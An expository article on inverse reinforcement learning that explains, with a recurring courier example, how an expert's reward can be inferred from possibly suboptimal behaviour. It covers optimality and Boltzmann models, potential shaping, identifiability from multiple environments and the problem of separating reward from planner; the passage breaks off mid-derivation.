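# Inferring an expert's reward from behaviour when the expert may be suboptimal

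## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The name also covers the methods for solving that problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Revealed preference, an older idea in economics, similarly infers a person's ranking of options from her choices. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that work on preferences mostly deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with long sequences of them, in which earlier actions change what is possible later.

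Most IRL methods assume that the expert pursues the reward perfectly, or perfectly apart from some random noise. ("Expert" is the field's word for whoever is being observed, skilled or not.) Real experts rarely behave this way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of human raters whose judgements train language models and robot operators of uneven proficiency. When an expert is bad at getting what it wants, its behaviour reflects both its goals and its lack of skill, and an observer has to separate the two to infer the reward.

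### States, policies and rewards

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions A, and dynamics τ(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state; in some papers it also depends on the next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

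A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it can expect to collect from a given starting point:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach. The suboptimality of a policy is then the shortfall V*(s) − V^π(s). Regret is the same subtraction, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write as

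Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s).

Suboptimality usually describes how far the expert falls short under its own reward, while regret usually describes what someone else loses by acting on a wrong guess about that reward.

Both quantities are measured in units of reward, which have no natural scale. Doubling every reward makes the same behaviour twice as suboptimal. Kim and colleagues therefore fix the scale before they call any expert "at most ε suboptimal", by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one.

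### The problem, and why anyone wants a reward

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. He and Andrew Ng formalised it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to acquire a skill from someone who has it and to find out what reward a natural system optimises. They also characterised the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and found that there are a great many.

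Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem without requiring the expert to be optimal. An observer sees a policy that came from an unknown reward R, under some dynamics and some discount factor, and must produce a reward as close to R as possible. To do this, the observer needs a rule that connects rewards to behaviour, called a behavioural model. Three behavioural models dominate the field. In the first, the expert is exactly optimal. In the second, the expert is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), so better actions are more likely and a high β means few mistakes. In the third, the expert maximises causal entropy, which amounts to receiving a bonus for keeping its behaviour random.

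A machine can learn to drive as people do without inferring a reward, by copying what drivers do in each situation. This is imitation learning, and it works without assuming that the drivers are any good. Ng and Russell's reason for inferring the reward is that it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Alexander gives the example of a car that must stop at red lights, stay off the pavement and avoid pedestrians. Nobody can say offhand how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. IRL takes the features as given and tries to infer their weights from human driving.

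Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring a reward is more useful than copying the expert's behaviour when the learner must work in new environments, when it must outperform the humans it learns from, or when somebody needs to interpret what it has learnt.

The value of inferring a reward for use in new environments is easiest to see in economics, where the related field of dynamic discrete choice uses much the same mathematics to estimate preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied little, so past data show almost nothing about how Danes would behave under a low one, and a model that only copied their past behaviour would not help predict it. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated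 car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to calculate how buyers would behave at other rates. They estimated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Still, Ng and Russell's description of the reward as "transferable" is too strong without further assumptions or data. Skalse and Abate prove that under all three common behavioural models, a reward learnt under one set of dynamics comes with no guarantee under another, however slightly the two differ.

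*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It shows that its algorithm finds a policy that scores close to the expert on the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. An algorithm can therefore match an expert without finding the right weights, but outperforming the expert depends more on the inferred reward, because a policy that departs from the expert's has nothing else to guide it.

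Sometimes the observer wants to know the reward itself. Biologists have used IRL to understand animal behaviour, and Russell has proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans examine this proposal in an AI Alignment Forum post about what goes wrong when the model of the human is false.

### A courier and two routes

A courier drives from the same depot to the same office every morning and can take route A or route B. Over 100 days the courier takes A on 73 of them and B on 27. As an MDP this is about as small as they come, with one state and two actions. Yet an observer who wants to know what the courier cares about has several explanations to choose from:

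- The courier mildly prefers A. On most days that settles it, and on some days a small consideration that the observer cannot see tips the balance towards B.
- The courier strongly prefers A but is careless, and on 27 mornings took the wrong turning.
- The courier does not care about the routes as such and wants only to arrive early, but has a false belief about the traffic on A.
- The courier takes A out of habit, and the habit sometimes lapses.

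The 27 exceptions need explaining whether the courier has a mild preference or a strong one carelessly followed. Rawat and Rust observe that one action in an MDP is nearly always strictly best, so a flawless courier whose whole situation was visible to the observer would take the same route every day. Econometricians usually assume that the courier sees part of the situation that they do not, so that all 100 choices were right. IRL researchers often attribute the variation to noise in the courier's choices. Under the standard assumptions, both explanations give the same formula for the choice probabilities, so the same curve can describe a courier who never errs and one who errs on more than a quarter of mornings.

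The explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, given an accurate traffic report, a courier with the false belief may well switch routes while one acting from habit keeps to the same route. But the record includes no day on which the courier had such a report.

### What stands in the observer's way

Even if the observer knows that the expert is optimal, many rewards fit the expert's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Potential shaping also preserves the optimal policies of any reward. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, s is the current state and s′ is the next. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem that, for experts with entropy-style noise, behaviour alone determines the reward only up to potential shaping.

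Skalse and Abate find this ambiguity harmless under each of the common behavioural models, provided that one uses the learnt reward in the environment it came from. More data of the right kind can also reduce the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the agent under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant.

Inferring the reward is harder when the expert's rationality is also unknown, because the observer must infer both the reward and how competently the expert pursues it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a separate problem because observing the agent in more environments may not solve it. Extra environments helped in the previous case only because the observer already knew how the expert turns rewards into actions. Without that knowledge, a new combination of reward and error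 can explain whatever the expert does next.

The observer can get around this problem by assuming, for example, that the courier is Boltzmann-rational and fitting that model to the courier's behaviour. The danger is then misspecification, meaning that the assumed model may be false. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. In their set-up a fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. They ran IRL with a model that allows only optimal choice plus random noise. After six days of waiting, this model assigned high probability to the task being not worth the tedium to her. When she finally did the work, that probability jumped back to roughly its starting value, since the model could explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting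 (giving extra weight to the immediate present), never assigned high probability to the task being not worth it to her.

Some false assumptions do much less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit that an observer who misjudges only how noisy the expert is will infer a rescaled version of the reward. But Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error about the discount factor or the dynamics can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Whether an approximately correct model is safe to use therefore depends on which of its assumptions are wrong.

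### Which reward?

Suppose the observer gets past all of this and announces that she has found the courier's reward. She might mean any of three things.

She might mean the reward that best fits the choices, which is easy to find. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. For the courier, that gives about −0.31 for route A and −1.31 for route B. An agent who chooses with probability proportional to exp(reward) will then take A on 73 per cent of days, which fits the courier's choices perfectly. The fit would be equally perfect under every explanation on the list, because the two rewards are just the logarithms of the observed frequencies.

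She might instead mean the reward the courier is pursuing when choosing a route, such as the shortest drive given what the courier believes about traffic. This is a claim about how the courier makes decisions, and it could be false even if the inferred reward fits the courier's routes perfectly. If the courier chooses routes by habit, there may be no reward over routes for her to find.

Or she might mean the intended objective, which is what the courier is trying to achieve or would endorse on reflection. This can differ from what a decision process pursues. If Alice discounts hyperbolically, her decision process favours rest each morning, though she may care a great deal about finishing. Steinhardt and Evans give a sharper example, a pilot who hits back by reflex when somebody attacks him. The blow may not be evidence of his values, but software that labels it as an action treats it as evidence.

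Uses of IRL differ in which of these they need. A good fit is enough to predict more of the same behaviour or to imitate it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled drivers' route preferences from noisy data and used the model to infer destinations from partly completed trips. Whether those inferences succeed does not depend on what the drivers really wanted. Much the same is true of the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. That is a considerable practical success, but it does not show whether the fitted preferences are the travellers' own.

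Predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to whether an inferred reward is correct. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve a goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days, even though the person values the goal rather than the task.

Predicting behaviour under changed conditions requires more than a reward that fits the observed behaviour. Whether the courier switches after a traffic report depends on the courier's decision process, including its errors, so the observer needs to know both the reward the courier pursues and how the courier's decisions go wrong. Helping the courier, or doing the job better by the courier's own standards, requires knowing the intended objective, as does judging that a tax reform leaves people better off. The Danish study draws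 that conclusion by assuming that car buyers choose rationally, which makes the three rewards coincide, but they can differ when the expert is suboptimal.

### What could settle it

A mathematical proof can establish what unlimited data could reveal about an expert's reward under an assumed model of behaviour. If the proof shows that the data cannot determine the reward, no algorithm can recover it under that model. The proof cannot show that any actual courier behaves as the model assumes.

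A researcher who simulates a courier chooses its reward, so she can measure how much the estimated reward differs from the true one. But she also chooses what kind of error the courier makes, and a method that handles that kind may fail on one that nobody thought to simulate.

In a few real settings, hardly anyone disputes the goal. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players. That work counts winning the game as 1 and losing it as 0, then infers what servers believe about how each serve affects their chances. One can also withhold the known goal from an IRL method and test whether the method finds it. Trained AI models allow a similar test because their developers know which reward they used in training, although the finished model may not pursue that reward.

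When people make choices in ordinary life, nobody knows their true reward. Researchers can still test whether an inferred reward predicts new choices, and economists have tests of whether any consistent ranking could have produced the choices already observed. But a courier with a settled but false belief about the traffic could pass both tests, so passing them doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct.

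## Proofs about an expert who is optimal or errs at random

Suppose the observer knows the expert's exact policy, the dynamics and the discount factor, and correctly assumes either that the expert is optimal or that the expert errs at random in a particular way. Even then, the expert's behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. But these assumptions make it possible to prove exactly what can be inferred about the reward, and more can be inferred when the expert errs at random than when the expert is optimal.

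### An expert who never errs

Ng and Russell's condition tests whether a given reward could explain an optimal expert's policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. The policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is a list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π is the same matrix for the expert's own choices, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse expands to the sum (I − γP_π)⁻¹R = R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the discounted reward that the expert collects from each state onwards. Multiplying this by P_a gives the reward the expert can expect after taking action a once and then returning to its usual policy. The condition therefore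 means that no single deviation, in any state, would leave the expert better off.

If R = 0, the left-hand side is zero for every policy, so the zero reward always passes. Any constant reward passes too, because an expert who receives the same amount everywhere has no reason to prefer one action to another. Watching the expert in more environments doesn't help, since an indifferent expert may do anything, including what this expert did. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm that could always recognise an indifferent expert would have to misjudge some expert with real preferences who behaves in the same way. They therefore ask an algorithm to find the reward only when the true reward is not constant.

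Excluding constant rewards still leaves many others under which the expert is optimal. For example, a reward function can give a fixed positive reward for the action the expert takes in each state and zero for any other action. The fixed reward has to be the same in every state, or the expert might do better by detouring to a state with a higher one. The expert is optimal under this reward function, but the function merely restates the expert's policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention a similar construction in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

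The rewards that pass the test form a convex cone, meaning that any positive multiple of a passing reward also passes, and so does the sum of any two passing rewards. The reward weights that pass also form a convex cone, because each inequality is linear in the weights.

The cone can be wide. Suppose the courier's reward for a route depends on the minutes it saves and the traffic lights it avoids, with weights w₁ and w₂. Route A saves one more minute than B and avoids two more lights. If the courier always took A, the weights would have to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0. On Saturdays the courier drives to a warehouse instead, and always takes a route that saves two more minutes than the alternative and avoids one more light. That adds 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. The weights that satisfy both inequalities fill the wedge between the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2). This wedge includes couriers who care only about minutes,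 couriers who care only about lights, and couriers who like stopping at lights, provided a minute matters to them at least twice as much as a light.

Researchers usually add a rule for picking one reward from such a cone. Ng and Russell's rule, as Amin and Singh describe it, selects the reward that makes the expert's actions best by the widest margin, less a penalty for large rewards. Amin and Singh tested this rule on simulated agents in 100 random 10-by-10 mazes, with ten strengths of penalty. In each maze, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best combination gave an average error of more than 5 on the square where the error was largest. The agents were optimal and the observer saw their whole policy, so neither mistakes nor missing data can explain the error.

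### An expert who errs at random

The assumption that the expert is exactly optimal fits the real courier badly. An optimal expert takes two different actions in the same state only if they are equally good. The observer would therefore have to conclude that the courier is indifferent between the routes, whether the courier took A on 73 days and B on 27, or A on 99 days and B on 1.

A Boltzmann-rational expert gives her much more to work with. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the immediate reward and what follows. The expert chooses with probability

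π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Divide the probability of A by the probability of B. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

ln[π(A | s) / π(B | s)] = β(Q(s, A) − Q(s, B)).

The observer can estimate the left-hand side, the log-odds, by counting the expert's choices. For the courier it is ln(73/27), or about 1. Nothing follows the choice of route in this example, so the values are just the rewards, and β × (reward of A − reward of B) ≈ 1. An expert who errs in this particular way reveals how much better one action is, and not only which is better, as an exactly optimal expert would, because it makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

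The equation fixes only the product of β and the reward difference, so β = 1 with a difference of 1 fits exactly as well as β = 10 with a difference of 0.1. Reward has no natural units, so both could describe the same courier in different units. The ambiguity becomes a problem when something else fixes the units. If the rewards are in euros, the observer can't tell a careless courier who loses a euro on each B morning from a careful one who loses ten cents.

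More data would not help her determine β on its own. With 100 days, the log-odds have a standard error of about 0.23, so the product could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. Ten thousand days would shrink the error tenfold, but that would only make her estimate of the product more precise.

With reward weights, each comparison gives one equation. Take the two features again, and write the weights as already multiplied by β. On weekdays the feature differences are (1, 2) and the log-odds are 1, so

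w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

A whole line of weights satisfies this equation. The courier may care only about minutes, with weights (1, 0), or only about lights, with weights (0, 0.5), or may positively like red lights, with weights (3, −1). On Saturdays the differences are (2, 1). Suppose that the courier now takes the better route on about 62 days in 100, for log-odds of 0.5. Then

2w₁ + w₂ = 0.5,

and only the weights (0, 0.5) satisfy both equations. This courier drives to avoid traffic lights and puts no weight on minutes. Two comparisons have replaced the wedge with a point, up to the unknown β.

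The two comparisons have to be different enough. If Saturday's differences had been (2, 4), the second equation would have repeated the first. Near-repeats also cause problems. If the differences were (1, 2) on weekdays and (1, 2.1) on Saturdays, log-odds of 1 and 1.05 would again give weights of (0, 0.5), but log-odds of 1 and 1.1 would give (−1, 1), meaning that the courier dislikes saving time. The log-odds change from 1.05 to 1.1 if the courier takes the route on 75 Saturdays in 100 instead of 74. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their more general equations, where small errors in the estimated policy can produce large errors in the reward even when the reward is identifiable in principle.

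### Maximum-entropy IRL

The maximum-entropy expert arrives at the same formula by another road. In each state it chooses action probabilities m(a) to maximise

Σ m(a)Q(s, a) + λH(m), where H(m) = −Σ m(a) ln m(a).

The entropy H is larger when the expert spreads its choices more evenly, and λ sets how much the expert values that spread. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing. This requires Q(s, a) − λ ln m(a) to be the same for every action, so m(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ.

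In the usual definitions, a Boltzmann-rational expert values each action as if it will make no mistakes afterwards, while a maximum-entropy expert takes into account its own future randomness and the bonus it receives for that randomness. This difference disappears for a courier who makes one choice a day.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues used on drivers' routes, fits a reward under this kind of model. When the dynamics are deterministic, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(its total reward). If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best-fitting weights make the model's expected total of each feature equal the expert's average total. If the only feature is whether the courier took A, the fitted model must give A a probability of 73 per cent, which again gives a reward difference of ln(73/27) when β = 1.

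In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that one standard version of this fitting problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. They also prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories, provided that the behaviour identifies the weights. If it does not, the function that the algorithm minimises is flat in exactly the directions that the behaviour does not determine, and observing more trajectories does not change this.

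### Why potential shaping cancels

Unlike the one-step courier, an expert with many steps ahead of it may choose an action either for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the choice looks the same in both cases. This is because log-odds reveal differences in Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows.

Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, exploits this. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted additions are

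[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Since γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the value of every policy from that state equally and does not change which policies are optimal. Shaping also lowers Q(s, a) by the same Φ(s) for every action in a state, so the log-odds do not change either.

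For example, suppose route A crosses a bridge and route B goes straight to the office. The courier's true reward for setting out on A is 1 more than for setting out on B, and nothing else matters. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be −10 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else. Shaping subtracts 9 from the reward for setting out on A and adds 10 to the reward for leaving the bridge one step later. That 10 is worth 9 when the courier sets out, so the two changes cancel. A courier with the shaped reward would therefore choose A and B exactly as often as before, even though the reward appears to describe someone who dreads setting out on A and loves getting off the bridge.

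A myopic expert, who looks only at immediate rewards, and a far-sighted one can both produce trajectories with probability proportional to exp(total reward). The far-sighted expert can do so when the dynamics are deterministic, the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting, because the future values in successive choice probabilities then cancel just as the potentials do. Cao and colleagues suggest that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat the expert as myopic, since a myopic expert could produce this distribution, but using the formula doesn't commit the observer to that assumption.

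### Exactly what stays ambiguous

Potential shaping shows that some ambiguity must remain. Cao and colleagues show how much there is for a maximum-entropy expert whose λ is known. Pick any number v(s) for each state. There is then exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and gives each state the value v(s):

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a)v(s′).

If every v(s) is zero, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert chooses it, as with the courier's −0.31 and −1.31 earlier. Other choices of v give all the other rewards that fit. Any two rewards that fit differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

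Counting also gives the size of the ambiguity. With 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to one, so each state supplies three independent numbers, or 300 in all. The missing 100 are the values v(s). For the one-state courier, only one number is missing, a constant that one can add to the reward of both routes.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this result to possibly infinite sets of states and actions, such as positions on a road or angles of a steering wheel. They fix the dynamics, the distribution of starting states and the number of steps. Two rewards then lead a maximum-entropy expert to the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes to the reward in situations with probability zero, such as driving on streets that no route from the depot can reach.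 This exception is small for a maximum-entropy expert, who tries every available action with some probability and so eventually visits everything it can reach.

Applied to reward weights, their result says that behaviour fails to reveal a change in the weights exactly when the resulting change in reward is potential shaping, with the same exception. These changes depend on the features and the dynamics but not on the true weights, so an observer who knows the dynamics can work out, before watching the expert, which weights she will be able to identify. If no combination of her features amounts to potential shaping, a single environment is enough to identify the weights.

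### When the ambiguity matters

Because of the cancellation, potential shaping is harmless in the environment the reward came from, where it preserves the ranking of policies and the regret of each one. A learner can maximise any reward that fits a maximum-entropy expert and do better than the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward.

The guarantees are weaker when the expert is exactly optimal, because a zero reward also fits the expert's behaviour, and a learner who maximises it may do anything. The observer can rule out the zero reward if she knows that the expert takes each optimal action some of the time, since any action the expert never takes must then be worse.

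A shaped reward can produce the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change, as the bridge example shows. Suppose that a bypass opens and route A now leads straight to the office. The true reward for setting out on A is still 1 more than for B, so the courier still prefers A. If the observer has settled on the shaped reward, however, it still subtracts 9 for setting out on A but no longer adds 10 for leaving the bridge, because the courier no longer crosses it. Under this reward A is worse than B by 8, and a learner who maximises it will take B every day, even though the shaped reward fitted the courier's behaviour perfectly before the road changed. This is a small instance of Skalse and Abate's result about changed dynamics.

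The observer could not avoid the problem by letting the reward depend on the next state as well. The charge of 9 would then apply only to trips that reach the bridge, but the old record does not constrain the reward for going straight from the depot to the office by A, because the courier had never done so.

### Watching the expert in more than one environment

If the observer had watched the courier for a while after the by-pass opened, she would have seen the preference for A persist and could have ruled out the shaped reward. Data from several environments can remove much of the ambiguity in this way, though how much depends on the kind of expert.

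Amin and Singh study an exactly optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state. They separate ambiguity about the reward's scale and offset, which no experiment can remove, from the rest, which better experiments can remove. Two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, or if both are constant. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) over four states are equivalent. In one of their examples of removable ambiguity, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, and the observer can't tell whether a square y on the way is also rewarding. The observer can find out by moving the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. The agent then goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding too.

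Few experiments are enough if the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will. She first gives the agent choices between pairs of states, keeping the winners until one best state remains, and finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for every other state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent prefers the gamble, the experimenter raises α; if not, she lowers it. Each experiment halves the range in which the state's reward can lie, and she can run the search for all the states at once. The number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error she will tolerate. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, she needs about twenty experiments.

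Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings. For an experimenter with a limited set of environments, they propose choosing at each step the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining rewards. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

A maximum-entropy expert's behaviour gives equations for the reward instead of inequalities, so two environments are often enough. Two discount factors can also be enough. For example, suppose two couriers have the same reward and β = 1, but one is patient (γ = 0.9) and the other impatient (γ = 0.5). Choosing A over B brings D more reward today and E more tomorrow, and makes no difference after that. The patient courier's log-odds of choosing A are 1, so D + 0.9E = 1. Many values satisfy this equation, including D = 1 and E = 0, D = 0.1 and E = 1, and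 D = −0.8 and E = 2. The impatient courier chooses A on about 65% of days, which gives log-odds of about 0.6, so D + 0.5E = 0.6. Subtracting the equations gives E = 1 and D = 0.1, so nearly all of A's advantage comes from tomorrow's reward. The observer must know both discount factors to do this calculation, and Skalse and Abate have shown that the inferred reward can be badly wrong if she has them wrong.

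The identification theorem of Cao and colleagues covers such pairs of discount factors as well as pairs of dynamics, provided that the two settings differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for this that a computer can check. The unknowns are the two experts' values for each state, which makes 2|S| numbers, where |S| is the number of states. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation, because both experts' behaviour must imply the same reward. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the equations have rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that this many of them are independent, which is one fewer than the number of unknowns because the constant remains undetermined.

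In a grid of 100 squares with four actions, for example, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns, and the observer needs 199 of the equations to be independent. Rolland and colleagues simulated two such grids, one where 40 per cent of moves went to a random neighbouring square and one where 20 per cent did. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant.

If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition is that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank |S| − 1. Roughly, the actions must lead to sufficiently different states. The same condition determines whether a single expert is enough when the reward is known to depend only on the state.

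When the dynamics are estimated, tiny errors can make dependent equations look independent in a rank check, and the observer would then trust a reward that the data do not determine. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin for the check, which grows with the error in the estimated dynamics and with the square root of the number of actions.

A deadline can partly substitute for a second environment. Cao and colleagues generalise a 2021 result by Kim et al. (a different paper from the 2026 one on suboptimal experts). The expert has a fixed number of steps, its reward does not change over time, and the observer knows the final payoff. On the last step, only that known payoff remains after the immediate reward, so the expert's choices reveal differences in immediate reward. Its earlier choices depend on the same immediate rewards but also on more of what follows, so comparing steps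 separates immediate from future rewards. With deterministic dynamics, it is sufficient that the expert can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d moves, and has at least d + 1 steps.

The method fails if the expert moves in a strict cycle. A courier who can only alternate between depot and office will behave the same way if one adds c to the reward for each depot visit and subtracts c/γ from the reward for each office visit.

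### What more environments cannot identify

Rolland and colleagues prove that in any environment with an exogenous variable, an observer cannot infer some parts of the reward, however many experts they watch. An exogenous variable is one that evolves independently of the expert's actions, such as the weather. The courier may love or hate rain, but no choice of route affects whether it rains, so the observer cannot infer from the courier's routes how much the courier minds rain itself.

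This gap is often harmless, because a learner can't affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues give a condition for when it is harmless. Every reward that fits the old experts yields an optimal policy in the new environment if and only if watching one more expert there would not narrow down the reward any further.

The researchers illustrate this with a grid of 400 states in which wind pushes the agent about. Observing four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, did not reveal the true reward. But the reward the researchers recovered from these experts gave the optimal policy under winds that none of the four had faced.

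Restricting the form of the reward can make it exactly identifiable. Rolland and colleagues study a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With an unrestricted reward, the equations from two experts had rank 552, but identification required rank 799. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the weights became exactly identifiable, with no unknown constant. This result depended largely on the economics behind those three features, and an observer who chose the wrong features would have had no such guarantee.

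All of these proofs about noisy experts assume the form of the noise is known. Rolland and colleagues show that their proofs also hold if one replaces entropy with any strongly convex function, but they leave open whether this broader class captures how real people behave.

An observer with only one environment can't test whether an expert fits the maximum-entropy model, because by the formula of Cao and colleagues, every policy that gives each action some probability is what a maximum-entropy expert would do under some reward. With two environments, she can test the model. In the grid, 200 unknowns have to satisfy 400 equations, and if the experts are not what she assumed, usually no reward will fit them both. If no reward fits, she knows that at least one of her assumptions is false, but not whether the two experts have different rewards, she has a discount factor wrong, or their mistakes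 follow some other pattern. If she is free to change her account of their mistakes, she can make many rewards fit again.

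## Proofs about an expert whose rationality is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in two lines that an observer who is free to change her account of the expert's mistakes can make any reward fit the expert's behaviour. Most of their paper concerns the natural reply that she should prefer the simplest explanation, and there they rely partly on proof and partly on a conjecture.

### Splitting a policy in two

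A planner p is a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy. It captures everything that affects how the expert pursues a reward, including skill, carelessness, habits and false beliefs. Exact optimality and Boltzmann-rationality with β = 1 are both planners. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed expert's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that an expert with that planner and reward would behave in exactly the same way.

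Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in situations that never arise. The observer can therefore predict the expert perfectly, and her only task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward. The policies are deterministic and the rewards lie between −1 and 1. The courier example fits this setting if each of the 100 mornings counts as a separate state, so that the policy is a list of 100 routes.

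Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

So the courier may love route A, hate it, or care only about passing the bakery on route B. Compatibility restricts the planner slightly, because p must be able to produce π, but it does not restrict the reward at all.

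Nobody plans like the courier in this proof, who would drive the same way whatever the courier wanted. But a less peculiar planner causes the same trouble. Put β = −1 into the Boltzmann formula, so that the courier takes the worse route more often than the better one, and let the courier prefer B by 1. With a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B, the probability of A is

exp(−1 × 0) / [exp(−1 × 0) + exp(−1 × 1)] = 1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73.

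A courier who prefers B but usually chooses the wrong option takes A on 73 days in 100, just as often as a courier with β = 1 whose reward for A is 1 higher than for B.

Bayesian statistics offers no way round this. To find how probable the policy is under a reward R, the observer has to sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

She cannot compute the sum without P(p), her prior belief about planners. Suppose she allows only β = 1 and β = −1, thinks β = 1 is 99 per cent likely, and starts with no idea which route the courier prefers. After 100 days she will be 99 per cent sure that the courier prefers A. That figure is the probability she gave β = 1 at the start, and it will be the same after 10,000 days. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's claim that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be the case without some further premise.

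### Why more environments need not help

The courier still preferred A after the bypass opened, which showed that the shaped reward was false. The observer could infer this only because they already knew how the courier turns rewards into choices.

For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative, −p, as the planner that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Negating the planner and the reward together then changes nothing:

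−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

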